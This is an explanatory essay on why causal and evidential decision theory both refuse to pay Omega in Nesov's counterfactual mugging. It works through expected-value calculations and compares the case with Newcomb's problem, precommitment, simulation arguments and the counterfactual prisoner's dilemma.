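# Why causal and evidential decision theory refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging

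## Omega's offer and what it is worth before the toss

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. Omega, an honest and highly reliable predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin and is asking you for $100 because the coin landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You are free to refuse, and you get nothing in return if you pay.

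Much of the philosophical debate about predictors is between causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). According to CDT, you should choose the act whose effects are best in expectation, while according to EDT, you should choose the act that would be the best news, meaning the one that most strongly indicates a good outcome. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, call this the standard informal way to draw the contrast. The theories are best known for disagreeing, notably about Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle in which a predictor fills a box with money according to what it expects you to do, but they agree about counterfactual mugging. Someone who follows either theory will keep the $100 after learning that the coin landed tails, even though before the toss they would have welcomed a contract that forced them to hand it over.

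### The terms of the deal

Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a short post on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality. The problem depends heavily on the post's stipulations.

You know that Omega is completely honest, so you have no reason to doubt that it tossed a coin and had $10,000 to give. It can also predict what you would do if it asked for the money, even if it never asks. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks you nothing and uses its prediction to decide whether to pay you. You learn of this arrangement only after the coin has landed, so you can't prepare for it. Your decision now will affect nothing else in the world.

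A postscript adds that you will never meet Omega again and that the coin is deterministic. Nesov specifies a deterministic coin because of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If the coin were a quantum device, about half of reality would contain a version of you to whom the heads side of the deal applied, and you might care about that person. A deterministic coin comes up tails in the vast majority of branches, and Nesov tells the reader to disregard the rest.

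These conditions remove the ordinary reasons for paying. If Omega came back every week, paying $100 on tails would be a sensible investment in the next round, and one of the first commenters on the post wrote that paying is much less counterintuitive in a repeated game. Another commenter gave an everyday version. A company is selling the last two tickets for a $10,000 prize at $100 each. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one on your behalf, loses, and asks you for his $100 back. Several readers thought that you owe him the money. Others replied that the $100 is partly an investment in your long relationship with Bob, and that nothing in the story makes the prize conditional on your willingness to repay him. In counterfactual mugging, you have no relationship with Omega to invest in, and the prize does depend on your willingness to pay.

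The small sum also makes it easier to accept the story as described. When commenters replaced the $100 with the murder of fifteen people, one objection was that you would then have better grounds for thinking you had gone insane than for believing Omega.

Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley, came up with a similar case before Nesov did. A comment under Nesov's post quotes a 2007 report of it by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran. In von Korff's version, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. The traveller can give the beggar a penny. The god gives the traveller a gold coin if and only if the traveller would have given a penny had they met a beggar instead. Von Korff proposed planning all one's future decisions to maximise expected utility as it stands now, then sticking to the plan, which means giving the penny. To Easwaran, this seemed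 the best plan beforehand but very odd behaviour at the moment of meeting the beggar. The encounters recur daily, so a traveller who gives pennies can still receive gold on other days, whereas Nesov's case has only one toss.

### Acts and policies

Handing over $100 is an act, while "pay if asked after tails" is a policy, a rule that fixes an act for each observation one might make. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) defines an agent's policy as the collection of its decision rules, one for each decision it faces. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2009) uses a broader notion, a "comprehensive strategy", which assigns an act to every decision problem an agent could meet. Nesov's problem doesn't require anything this broad, because you have a choice to make only after tails. Leaving aside policies that randomise,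 you can either pay if asked or refuse if asked.

You can perform the act of paying only if the coin lands tails, but you have a policy about paying however it lands. Omega tries to predict that policy, so the $10,000 depends on the policy, and nobody receives it by paying.

A good policy can include an act that looks bad when the time comes to do it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with a different arrangement of losses. A blackmailer releases a virus only against victims who would give in. An agent with a policy of refusing escapes the blackmail, so refusing is the better policy. But once the virus is already out, CDT recommends paying.

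### The value of each policy

The ex ante value of a policy is its expected value before the toss. Suppose first that Omega always predicts correctly. Someone whose policy is to pay receives $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails. Someone whose policy is to refuse receives nothing on heads, because Omega foresees the refusal, and loses nothing on tails.

Paying: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

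Refusing: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

This is Nesov's own calculation. It simplifies by measuring value in dollars, but the two amounts are so far apart that ordinary caution about losing $100 is unlikely to reverse the result.

Because the coin is deterministic, the probability of 0.5 needs explaining. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, another LessWrong post from later in 2009, considers the answer that each outcome has a probability of one half for you until Omega reports the result. On this view, the 0.5 measures your ignorance. A physicist who had worked out in advance that this coin would land tails would value the policy of paying at minus $100. The $4,950 figure applies only while you don't know how the coin will land, and much of the later argument is about whether that earlier state of information should govern a choice you make after learning the result.

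Omega's predictions do not have to be perfect. Let a be the probability that it correctly predicts what you would do after tails, and assume that it is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who would refuse. Its accuracy matters only on heads, because on tails it asks for payment whatever it predicted. On heads, a payer receives the $10,000 with probability a, and a refuser receives it by mistake with probability 1 − a.

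Paying: 0.5 × a × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 5,000a − 50

Refusing: 0.5 × (1 − a) × 10,000 = 5,000(1 − a)

Paying is the better policy when 5,000a − 50 is greater than 5,000 − 5,000a, which is to say when a exceeds 0.505.

| Accuracy of Omega | Ex ante value of paying | Ex ante value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4,950 | $0 |
| 99% | $4,900 | $50 |
| 90% | $4,450 | $500 |
| 75% | $3,700 | $1,250 |
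| 50.5% | $2,475 | $2,475 |
| 50% | $2,450 | $2,500 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying has a higher expected value than a policy of refusing even if Omega predicts only slightly better than chance. For a price C and a prize P, Omega's accuracy must exceed 1/2 + C/(2P). This threshold is just 50.5% here because the $100 price is small compared with the $10,000 prize. Human judges of character might be that accurate, so the calculation doesn't require supernatural foresight. If Omega asked for $5,000 instead, it would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

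The same problem can arise without a stranger making an odd proposal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contains a card game equivalent to Nesov's problem. Alice draws a card, which is high or low with equal probability, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who understands perfectly how Alice thinks, then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high, so he does best by stating his honest estimate.

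If Alice's policy is to show low cards, she loses nothing when the card is low. But Bob then knows that any hidden card is high, so he answers 1 and she loses a dollar. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob's best answer is one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. Never showing a card is therefore the better policy, even though Alice could save 25 cents by showing a low card once she has it. Holding a low card corresponds to the coin landing tails in counterfactual mugging. Alice faces this problem without anyone making her an offer, simply because she wants to keep something private from someone who can work out her policy.

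### Binding oneself in advance

In a variant of the story, you learn of the deal before Omega makes its prediction and before the toss. You could then make a precommitment, a step taken in advance that binds your later choice. Nesov describes signing a contract with a third party under which you forfeit $1,000 if Omega asks for $100 and you refuse. After tails, you would lose $100 by paying and $1,000 by refusing, so a follower of either theory would pay. Omega foresees this and gives you $10,000 on heads.

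Without the contract, someone who follows CDT or EDT will refuse to pay after tails, so with a perfect predictor the deal is worth nothing to them. With the contract, the deal is worth $4,950. They should therefore be willing to pay any amount below $4,950 for the contract, or below $4,850 if Omega is 99% accurate. A follower of CDT values the contract because signing it causes Omega to predict payment, while a follower of EDT values it because signing is excellent evidence of that prediction. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, similarly calls it uncontroversial that anyone facing Newcomb's problem who can commit before the prediction should do so.

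CDT and EDT agree about precommitment only when the commitment comes early enough to influence Omega's prediction. Suppose the contract becomes available after Omega has made its prediction, with the coin still in the air. Signing can no longer affect the prediction, so under CDT the contract has an expected cost of $50 (half of $100) and no benefit. A follower of EDT would still want to sign, because signing is still good evidence that Omega predicted payment. Meacham makes the same point about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born.

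Even if you would have signed, it does not immediately follow that you ought to pay. Schwarz describes a fully bound agent as an automaton that executes an earlier plan and no longer decides anything. Nesov's contract leaves you a choice but attaches a $1,000 penalty to refusal, and the original problem has no such penalty. Meacham holds that a version of a problem with binding is a different problem. He concludes that if a theory gives bad results for agents who cannot bind themselves, it cannot be defended by saying that agents who could would have done fine, which is a problem for both causal and evidential decision theory. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had taken the opposite view in 2004, arguing that rational agents who cannot bind themselves are simply open to exploitation in some situations.

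Perhaps you should have become someone who pays in any such case, long before hearing of a particular deal. Whether that is wise depends on whom you expect to meet. A commenter under Nesov's post invented No-mega, an equally trustworthy being who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega and nothing to people who would have paid. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability q and Omega with probability 1 − q. If both predict perfectly, the policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − q) on average and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000q, so paying is better only if q is below about 33%. Schwarz constructs a similar reversal of Newcomb's problem and concludes that, without more information about the world, nobody can say which disposition would serve you better.

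Readers of the post answered the No-mega objection by pointing out that Omega is standing in front of you, so the probability that it exists is close to 1, while you have no evidence that No-mega exists. That seems right, but another commenter asked why, if you may take into account that you have met Omega, you may not also take into account that the coin landed tails. Once you do, paying only loses you money.

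In the problem as Nesov posed it, you had made no agreement with Omega and didn't know about it until after the coin landed. A policy of paying was worth $4,950 before the toss, but you had no occasion to choose a policy then. People on LessWrong usually use "winning" to mean what rational choice should achieve, and Nesov ended by asking whether giving up $100 for a benefit that exists only in a counterfactual counts as winning.

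## How the two theories calculate once the coin has landed tails

Omega has told you that the coin landed tails, and you have to decide whether to hand over $100. Under both CDT and EDT, you calculate the expected values of paying and refusing, then choose the act with the higher value. Isaacs and Levinstein write the two theories' calculations in the same notation, which makes it easy to see where they differ.

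EDT: value of A = Σ_K Pr(K | A) Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) u(K, C, A)

CDT: value of A = Σ_K Pr(K) Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) u(K, C, A)

A is an act, here paying or refusing. K describes everything relevant that your act doesn't causally influence, such as how the coin landed and what Omega predicted. C describes what your act does influence, such as whether $100 leaves your wallet. Together K, C and A fix an outcome, and u measures how much you want that outcome, which can be measured in dollars here. Pr gives your probabilities, so Pr(K | A) is the probability of K given that you do A. Σ means adding up the results for every possible K or C.

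The formulas differ only in how they weight K. EDT uses Pr(K | A), so an act gets credit for indicating that circumstances outside your control are good. CDT uses Pr(K), which is the same for every act, so an act gets credit only for what it causes. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* explains CDT's calculation with a diagram of causes and effects. You cut the arrows that lead into your act, set the act to "pay" or "refuse", and follow the arrows that lead out of it.

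Neither formula specifies whether to use your probabilities from before or after the toss. On the usual understanding, you use the ones you have when you choose. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), a LessWrong post, calls this version of EDT "updateful". An updateful agent takes the available act that is best given everything they know at the time. CDT has an updateful version too, and in this discussion unqualified "CDT" and "EDT" mean the updateful versions. You have learned that the coin landed tails, so Pr must already reflect it.

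### The calculation

The coin and the prediction can combine in four ways.

| Coin | Omega's prediction | What you gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | You would pay | You gain $10,000 and have no choice to make |
| Heads | You would refuse | You gain nothing and have no choice to make |
| Tails | You would pay | You lose $100 if you pay and nothing if you refuse |
| Tails | You would refuse | You lose $100 if you pay and nothing if you refuse |

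Conditioning on tails rules out both heads cases and rescales the probabilities of the two tails cases so that they add to 1. Suppose Omega is 99% accurate, and let r be the probability you assign, before deciding what to do, to Omega having predicted that you would pay.

EDT, paying: 0.99 × (−100) + 0.01 × (−100) = −$100

EDT, refusing: 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 0 = $0

CDT, paying: r × (−100) + (1 − r) × (−100) = −$100

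CDT, refusing: r × 0 + (1 − r) × 0 = $0

The two theories put different weights on Omega's possible predictions, but after tails the prediction makes no difference to what you gain or lose, so neither Omega's accuracy nor r affects the calculation. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a shortcut for EDT that leads to the same answer, which is to weight each possible outcome of an act by its probability given the act. Here the outcomes are certain: you lose $100 if you pay and nothing changes if you refuse.

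Paying is still very good evidence that Omega predicted you would pay. But that prediction is worth money only if the coin landed heads, and you now give heads a probability of zero. Conditioning on a further fact, such as the fact that you pay, can't raise a probability of zero. LessWrong's wiki entry, also titled *Counterfactual Mugging*, says that both theories refuse to pay. Its only reason for EDT is that EDT takes every kind of connection into account, which on its own sounds more like a reason to pay. EDT does take the connection between your act and the prediction into account, but that connection has no value after tails.

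EDT can't condition on an act to which you give a probability of zero, so if you were already certain that you would refuse, it couldn't assign any value to paying. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* treats this as a serious flaw in EDT as a general theory, but the calculation here only requires that you haven't completely ruled out either act.

The argument for refusing rests on three premises:

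1. You are certain that the coin landed tails.
2. You care only about what happens in the actual course of events, in which the coin landed tails.
3. Nothing you might gain or lose later depends on what you do now.

Given these premises, the only thing that depends on your choice is whether you keep $100. If one of them fails, EDT and sometimes CDT can recommend paying.

### You might be a simulation

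If the coin lands heads, Omega has to work out what you would have done after tails. It might simulate you, tell the simulation that the coin landed tails, and see whether it pays. If the simulation is detailed enough to have your thoughts and experiences, you can't tell from hearing "tails" whether you are the real person after tails or the simulated one after heads. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which of several observers you are.

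Suppose Omega runs one simulation on heads and none on tails. Because the coin is fair, you might give each possibility a probability of one half.

Paying: 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950

Refusing: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = $0

This total equals the ex ante value of a policy of paying, but here it is the value of an act performed after hearing "tails". Both theories now recommend paying. CDT does so because a simulated payment causes Omega to hand over the $10,000. Paying is better as long as your probability of being the simulation is above about 1%. The argument assumes that the simulation wants the real person to have the money, since a simulation that cared only about its own short existence would gain nothing by paying.

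This reasoning is hard to reconcile with Omega's honesty. On heads, Omega (or a simulated Omega) falsely tells the simulation that the coin landed tails. If Omega never says anything false, even to a simulation, then nobody hears "tails" after heads and you can't be the simulation. If Omega has to be truthful only to real people, its honesty can't make you certain that the coin landed tails, because you don't know whether you are a real person. Either way, someone who pays because they might be the simulation has stopped treating tails as known. *Counterfactual Mugging* doesn't specify how Omega makes its prediction, and Omega might be able to predict your choice without creating anyone who could wonder whether they were you.

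Ordinary doubt about the coin affects the two theories differently. Suppose there is a small probability h that the coin really landed heads, Omega misread it, and Omega will later correct the mistake by giving $10,000 to anyone it predicted would pay. With a perfect predictor, EDT values paying at 10,000h − 100 dollars and refusing at zero, so it recommends paying if h is above 1%. CDT still recommends refusing because the prediction has already been made and paying cannot change it, whereas in the simulation story the simulated act produces the prediction.

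### How many simulations, and what Omega does with them

Omega might also run a simulation on tails, perhaps because it always makes its prediction before looking at the coin. You could then also be a third person, a simulation whose payment affects nothing. If you give the three possibilities equal probability, paying has an expected value of $3,300. If you instead give heads and tails one half each and split the tails half equally between the real person and the simulation, the expected value is $4,975. Philosophers disagree about which assignment is right, but the prize is so large that you should pay on either.

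With a smaller prize, the number of simulations can change whether paying seems worthwhile. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on tails and offers only $100 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 101 = −$0.50, so refusing is better. But suppose Omega also runs two simulations on heads and none on tails. If you think you are equally likely to be any of the three people who might hear the request, your probability of being a simulation is 2/3. If you also count the full $100 for each simulation, you would value paying at 2/3 × 100 − 1/3 × 101 = $33. Yet if you played repeatedly and paid for this reason, you would lose money on average.

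The sum is wrong because it counts the prize twice, once for each simulation, although Omega pays it only once. Whether a follower of CDT makes this error depends on how Omega uses its simulations. If Omega bases its decision on one simulation picked at random, each has only a one-half chance of securing the prize, and paying is worth 2/3 × 50 − 1/3 × 101, or about −$0.33. If Omega requires both simulations to pay, a follower of CDT will do whatever they expect the other simulation to do. A follower of EDT takes their own payment as evidence that the other simulation also pays, so they value paying at $33 under either arrangement. They can avoid the loss by giving heads a probability of one half regardless of the number of simulations, which brings the value back to −$0.50.

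The original problem gives you none of this information. To justify paying because you might be a simulation, you need to know a lot about how Omega works, but for the ex ante calculation you only need to know how accurate Omega is.

### What Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) start from Newcomb's problem, where CDT values taking one box at $499,500 more than taking both if you have an even chance of being the predictor's simulation. They then ask whether this strategy can bring CDT into line with the best ex ante policy in general, given suitable beliefs about who and where you are.

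In this framework, you may randomise, and other parts of the world, called dependants, behave in ways that depend on your policy. Omega's prediction would be a dependant. Your beliefs follow Generalised Thirding, which makes your probability of being in a situation proportional to the expected number of copies of you in it. A policy is compatible with CDT if someone who expects to follow it can't do better by choosing another act.

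Their first theorem covers dependants whose behaviour you could reproduce by running a fixed number of simulations and applying a rule to the acts that the simulations choose. In such cases, a policy is compatible with CDT exactly when shifting a little probability towards any act would not improve it to first order, judged ex ante. The best ex ante policy always meets this condition. The result is the same for any simulation model that reproduces the dependants' behaviour. Cooper and colleagues prove a similar result without simulations, for dependants whose behaviour varies smoothly with your policy. In this version, you give some probability to being the dependant itself. An appendix extends the result to agents who might make any of several observations.

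In counterfactual mugging, if you would pay with probability p and Omega awards the prize with the same probability, your policy has an expected value of 4,950p dollars before the coin is tossed. This is highest when p is 1, so only the policy of paying with certainty passes the test.

In other problems, bad policies can also be compatible with CDT. In one of the paper's examples, a prisoner's dilemma between twins, one twin has to decide twice. The policies compatible with CDT are to cooperate with probability 0, about 0.36 or about 0.88. Cooperating with probability 0.88 is the best policy available, and 0.36 is the worst. Similarly, in the $101 game where both simulations must pay, always paying and always refusing are both compatible with CDT, although always paying loses money on average.

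The results also require the dependants' behaviour to change continuously with your policy. An Omega that rewarded only people who were more likely than not to pay would break this condition. Without it, Cooper and colleagues construct a problem in which the best policy is incompatible with CDT under any theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions. The theory must give some probability to your being each exact copy of you that might exist, and none to your being in a situation that has no chance of arising. The proofs also assume that the dependants randomise independently each time they act, and the paper shows that this assumption can't be dropped.

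Even where the theorems apply, they show only that some beliefs would lead a follower of CDT to pay, not that you should hold those beliefs. Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps you should identify with anything that is sure to act as you do, including a prediction in someone else's mind. That might be right, but in counterfactual mugging the prediction leads to a payout only if the coin lands heads. For that payout to give you a reason to pay, you would have to give heads some probability even after an honest Omega has told you that the coin landed tails.

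### Caring about the heads branch

Even if you are certain that your coin landed tails, you can have a reason to pay if a version of you exists for whom it landed heads. Suppose that the coin is a quantum device, that the many-worlds interpretation is correct, and that you care equally about yourself in both branches. K now includes what Omega predicted in the heads branch, which determines whether the version of you there gets money. Assume also that each branch has a weight of one half, that Omega is perfect, and that r is again your probability that it predicted you would pay.

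EDT, paying: 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950

EDT, refusing: 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 0 = $0

CDT, paying: 0.5 × r × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 5,000r − 50

CDT, refusing: 0.5 × r × 10,000 − 0.5 × 0 = 5,000r

EDT recommends paying, because paying is evidence that your counterpart in the heads branch has received $10,000. CDT recommends refusing, because nothing you do in the tails branch causes Omega's prediction in the heads branch, so paying is $50 worse whatever r is. If Omega is perfect, EDT recommends paying even if you care only slightly more than 1% as much about the person in the heads branch as about yourself.

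Here EDT recommends paying even though you have fully taken into account that your coin landed tails. You have learned which branch you are in, but the other branch still exists. Nesov's deterministic coin removes this reason for paying. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues similarly that when a coin has only one result, the world in which it landed the other way doesn't exist, so there is no motivation for deciding as if you had yet to learn the result. You could still have preferences about what would have happened in that world, and u could include them, but the payoffs in the original problem are sums of money that somebody actually gains or loses.

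### Meeting Omega again

If Omega comes back, paying now may affect its later predictions. Suppose there will be one more round, and paying today raises the probability that Omega will predict payment in that round by x. A favourable prediction is worth $10,000 on heads, so the increase is worth 0.5 × 10,000 × x, or 5,000x dollars. Setting aside any effect on what you pay in the later round, CDT recommends paying the $100 today if x is greater than 2%. LessWrong's wiki entry likewise says that CDT seems to recommend paying when the problem recurs.

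This depends on how Omega makes its later predictions. If it goes by your record, you can earn a good reputation by paying the $100. If it already understands you perfectly, it will know whether you would pay in the final round. A follower of CDT would not, because there is no later round for the payment to affect. Paying earlier can't change that prediction, so when everyone knows which round is last, there is no reason to pay in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

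Omega might also have made all its predictions before the first round. Paying today would then have no effect on them, so CDT would recommend refusing every time. EDT could still recommend paying in the early rounds, as long as paying today was strong enough evidence that Omega had predicted payment in later ones.

Nesov's stipulations exclude all of these cases, so in the original problem both theories still recommend refusing.

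## Why one-boxing in Newcomb's problem does not lead to paying

EDT recommends refusing to pay, even though it recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. There, it gives up a sure $1,000 because doing so is good evidence about what a predictor has already done. Handing Omega $100 is equally strong evidence of the same kind. But by the time Omega asks for the money, you know you have lost the coin toss, so Omega's prediction no longer affects what you receive.

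### One box or two

Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem in 1969, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. In it, a transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both.

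EDT, one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000

EDT, both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) arrive at the same two figures in *Functional Decision Theory*, which proposes a rival to both theories. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is already there, though it doesn't put the million there. Under EDT, this evidence counts in favor of the act. With these sums, EDT recommends taking one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, argue that problems with a similar structure are fairly common because the predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance. Employers, for example, predict whether their employees are trustworthy, and often do substantially better than chance.

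CDT recommends taking both boxes. Let p be the probability that the million is in the opaque box.

CDT, one box: 1,000,000p

CDT, both boxes: 1,000,000p + 1,000

Your choice can't change what is in the box, so p is the same in both lines and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. A follower of CDT who understands the predictor will take both even though they expect the opaque box to be empty. David Lewis defended this choice in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), whose title is the question one-boxers use to taunt two-boxers. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

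A friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted you to leave with as much money as possible would advise you to take both boxes, whether the opaque one was full or empty. Two-boxers find this persuasive. But because the advice is the same either way, you learn nothing about the contents from it, and EDT still recommends taking one box. If the friend tells you what is in the box, EDT recommends taking both.

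### Transparent boxes

In a variant of the problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it expects that you would take only that box if you saw the million in it. Suppose you see the million.

EDT, one box: $1,000,000

EDT, both boxes: $1,001,000

EDT now recommends taking both, as CDT does. You are certain that the million is there whichever act you condition on. MacDermott and colleagues explain the change with a causal graph. When the second box is opaque, your act is connected with your winnings in two ways. It determines which boxes you get, and it is evidence about your policy, which influenced the prediction and therefore the contents. Seeing the contents blocks the second connection. Only the direct effect of your act remains, and taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more.

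Philosophers have long used this case to argue about whether one-boxers' wealth shows that they choose well. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the argument as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and Chloe, who takes two. Chloe reminds Erica of an earlier game with transparent boxes. Both of them found the million missing, while a third player, Fred, found it in place and left the $1,000 behind. Erica agrees that Fred made a mistake, and Chloe points out that he still ended up richer than Erica. Gallow credits this argument to Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). Erica replies that she and Fred weren't making the same choice, because they had different evidence. In her view, you can judge people's choices by their average winnings only if they had the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires.

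By Erica's standard, refusing Omega is the better choice. Suppose Omega is a perfect predictor and deals with many people. Those who would pay on tails average $4,950, and those who would refuse average nothing. But only people who have heard "tails" have a choice to make, and those who pay end up $100 poorer than those who refuse. You could argue from wealth for paying only by counting the winnings of people who saw the coin land heads and never had to choose.

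Followers of EDT do badly when the boxes are transparent. The predictor usually foresees that they would take both boxes on seeing the million, so they usually find the second box empty. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that their expected winnings are $11,000, and that a binding commitment to take only the second box whenever it is full would raise this to $990,010. The last $10 comes from the 1% of cases in which the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty and they can still take the $1,000. As in counterfactual mugging, a policy with high expected winnings in advance includes an act that EDT recommends against when the time comes.

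Paying Omega is harder to defend, though, than leaving the $1,000 behind. With transparent boxes, what you see depends on what the predictor expects you to do. If you would take both boxes, you will probably never see the million, and if the predictor is perfect, you certainly won't. You could therefore argue that you see the million only because you are going to leave the $1,000. You can't make a similar argument after tails, because Omega asks payers and refusers alike. If you refuse, even a perfect Omega has made no mistake, since it predicted your refusal and would have given you nothing on heads.

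### Paying not to know

If looking at the money changes what you will do, and the predictor can foresee this, you may prefer not to look. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case called Optional Newcomb, in which the second box is opaque again. Before you choose, the experimenters will reveal its contents unless you pay them $1. The predictor is very good at foreseeing whether you will pay and which boxes you will take.

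Suppose you follow EDT and know that you will keep following it. If you let the experimenters reveal the contents, you will take both boxes whatever you learn, so the second box is probably empty. If you pay them to keep quiet, you will take one box, so it is probably full. The values below assume a predictor that is 99% accurate about your final choice in either case.

Paying not to know: 0.99 × 1,000,000 − 1 = $989,999

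Finding out: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000

EDT recommends paying the dollar, and on these figures it would recommend paying anything up to $979,000. A follower of CDT would keep the dollar, because they are going to take both boxes whether or not they pay, and nothing they do now can affect the contents.

Paying to avoid information looks foolish, and Isaacs and Levinstein accept that the case may be troublesome for EDT. They don't regard it as EDT's worst problem, because the dollar stops you from making a later choice that you already consider bad. You would rather commit for free to taking one box whatever you learn, but the experimenters don't offer that option.

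A follower of EDT might still be able to sign a contract to pay Omega, but only before hearing how the coin landed. For the same reason, they would then pay $1 to delay hearing the result until they had signed.

### How much heads has to weigh

You might also have partial information about the coin. Suppose Omega again predicts perfectly, and you must give it a binding answer while you think the probability of heads is q.

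EDT, agreeing to pay on tails: 10,000q − 100(1 − q)

EDT, refusing: $0

Agreeing is better when 10,000q is greater than 100(1 − q), which means when q is greater than 1/101, or just under 1%.

| Probability of heads (q) | Value of agreeing under EDT |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | $4,950 |
| 1/10 | $910 |
| 1/50 | $102 |
| 1/101 | $0 |
| 1/1,000 | −$89.90 |
| 0 | −$100 |

Suppose a bystander glimpsed the coin and tells you it landed tails. If the bystander misreads coins 5% of the time, q falls from 1/2 to 1/20, and agreeing is still worth $405 on average. If the bystander misreads only one coin in 200, q falls to 1/200 and agreeing loses an average of $49.50, so EDT recommends refusing. When an honest Omega tells you that the coin landed tails, q falls to zero.

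An imperfect predictor raises the threshold slightly. If Omega is right with probability a, agreeing raises the probability of a favourable prediction by 2a − 1, so q must exceed 1/(1 + 100(2a − 1)). This threshold is 1/99 for a predictor that is 99% accurate and 1/51 for one that is 75% accurate.

Your answer is equally good evidence about the prediction before the toss and after tails. With a 99% predictor, paying raises the probability that Omega predicted payment from 1% to 99%. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem raises the probability of the million by the same amount, which is worth $980,000, far more than the $1,000 you give up. In counterfactual mugging, the increase is worth $9,800q, where q is your probability that the coin lands heads. That is $4,900 before the toss and nothing after tails.

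Seeing the million in a transparent box and hearing "tails" therefore undermine EDT's reasoning in different ways. Once you have seen the million, you know what the predictor expected, and you can't learn anything more about it from your own act. After tails, you still don't know what Omega expected. Paying would be a good way to find out, but you would be spending $100 on information about a prize you already know you haven't won.

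Under CDT, a binding answer given after the prediction has only a cost, so CDT recommends refusing for any q below 1.

### When Omega asks on both sides

If EDT recommends refusing only because the prize is given when the coin lands the other way, it should recommend paying when the prize is available after the result you actually see. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which came from discussions on LessWrong, is a case of this kind. Omega, again a perfect predictor, tosses a coin and asks you for $100 whichever way it lands. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

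| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both sides | $0 | $0 |

Refusing leaves you $100 better off whatever you would have done on the other side of the coin, but paying on both sides is better than refusing on both, as in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the coin lands tails. CDT recommends refusing because paying can't influence what Omega predicted you would do on heads. For EDT, let x be the probability that Omega predicted you would pay on heads, given that you pay now, and let y be that probability given that you refuse now.

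EDT, paying: 10,000x − 100

EDT, refusing: 10,000y

EDT recommends paying if x exceeds y by more than one percentage point. If x were 80% and y were 30%, paying would be worth $7,900 and refusing $3,000. EDT can still recommend handing over the $100 even when you are certain that the coin landed tails and you never committed to paying. The reasoning resembles EDT's case for cooperating with a psychological twin in a prisoner's dilemma, which Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss. In that case, your cooperation is evidence that your twin is cooperating too.

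Some people on LessWrong thought that this variant strengthened the argument for paying in the original problem. Someone who pays on both sides gets $9,900 however the coin lands, while someone who considers only the possibilities consistent with what they have observed supposedly always gets nothing. That is true of followers of CDT, but not of followers of EDT whose choices on the two sides are correlated closely enough. One reader objected that paying in the variant benefits your actual self, whereas paying in the original problem could benefit only the person you would have been if the coin had landed heads. That objection seems correct, because only the variant puts the $10,000 in the world where you pay.

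It is less clear that your two choices are correlated. You make one after hearing "heads" and the other after hearing "tails", and a person could pay after one and refuse after the other. If your choice on tails is no evidence about what you would have done on heads, then x equals y and EDT recommends keeping the $100.

The usual reply is that the side of the coin gives you no reason to choose differently. If you and your twin were in rooms with different coloured walls, you would still expect to make the same choice. Similarly, an argument that persuades you to pay on tails would presumably have persuaded you on heads, and paying has to raise the probability of the prize by only one percentage point. This reply is good when the two requests are so alike, but it is weaker if Omega asks for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, since a person might well agree to one price and not the other. Paying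 after tails would then have to raise the probability of the prize by more than two percentage points.

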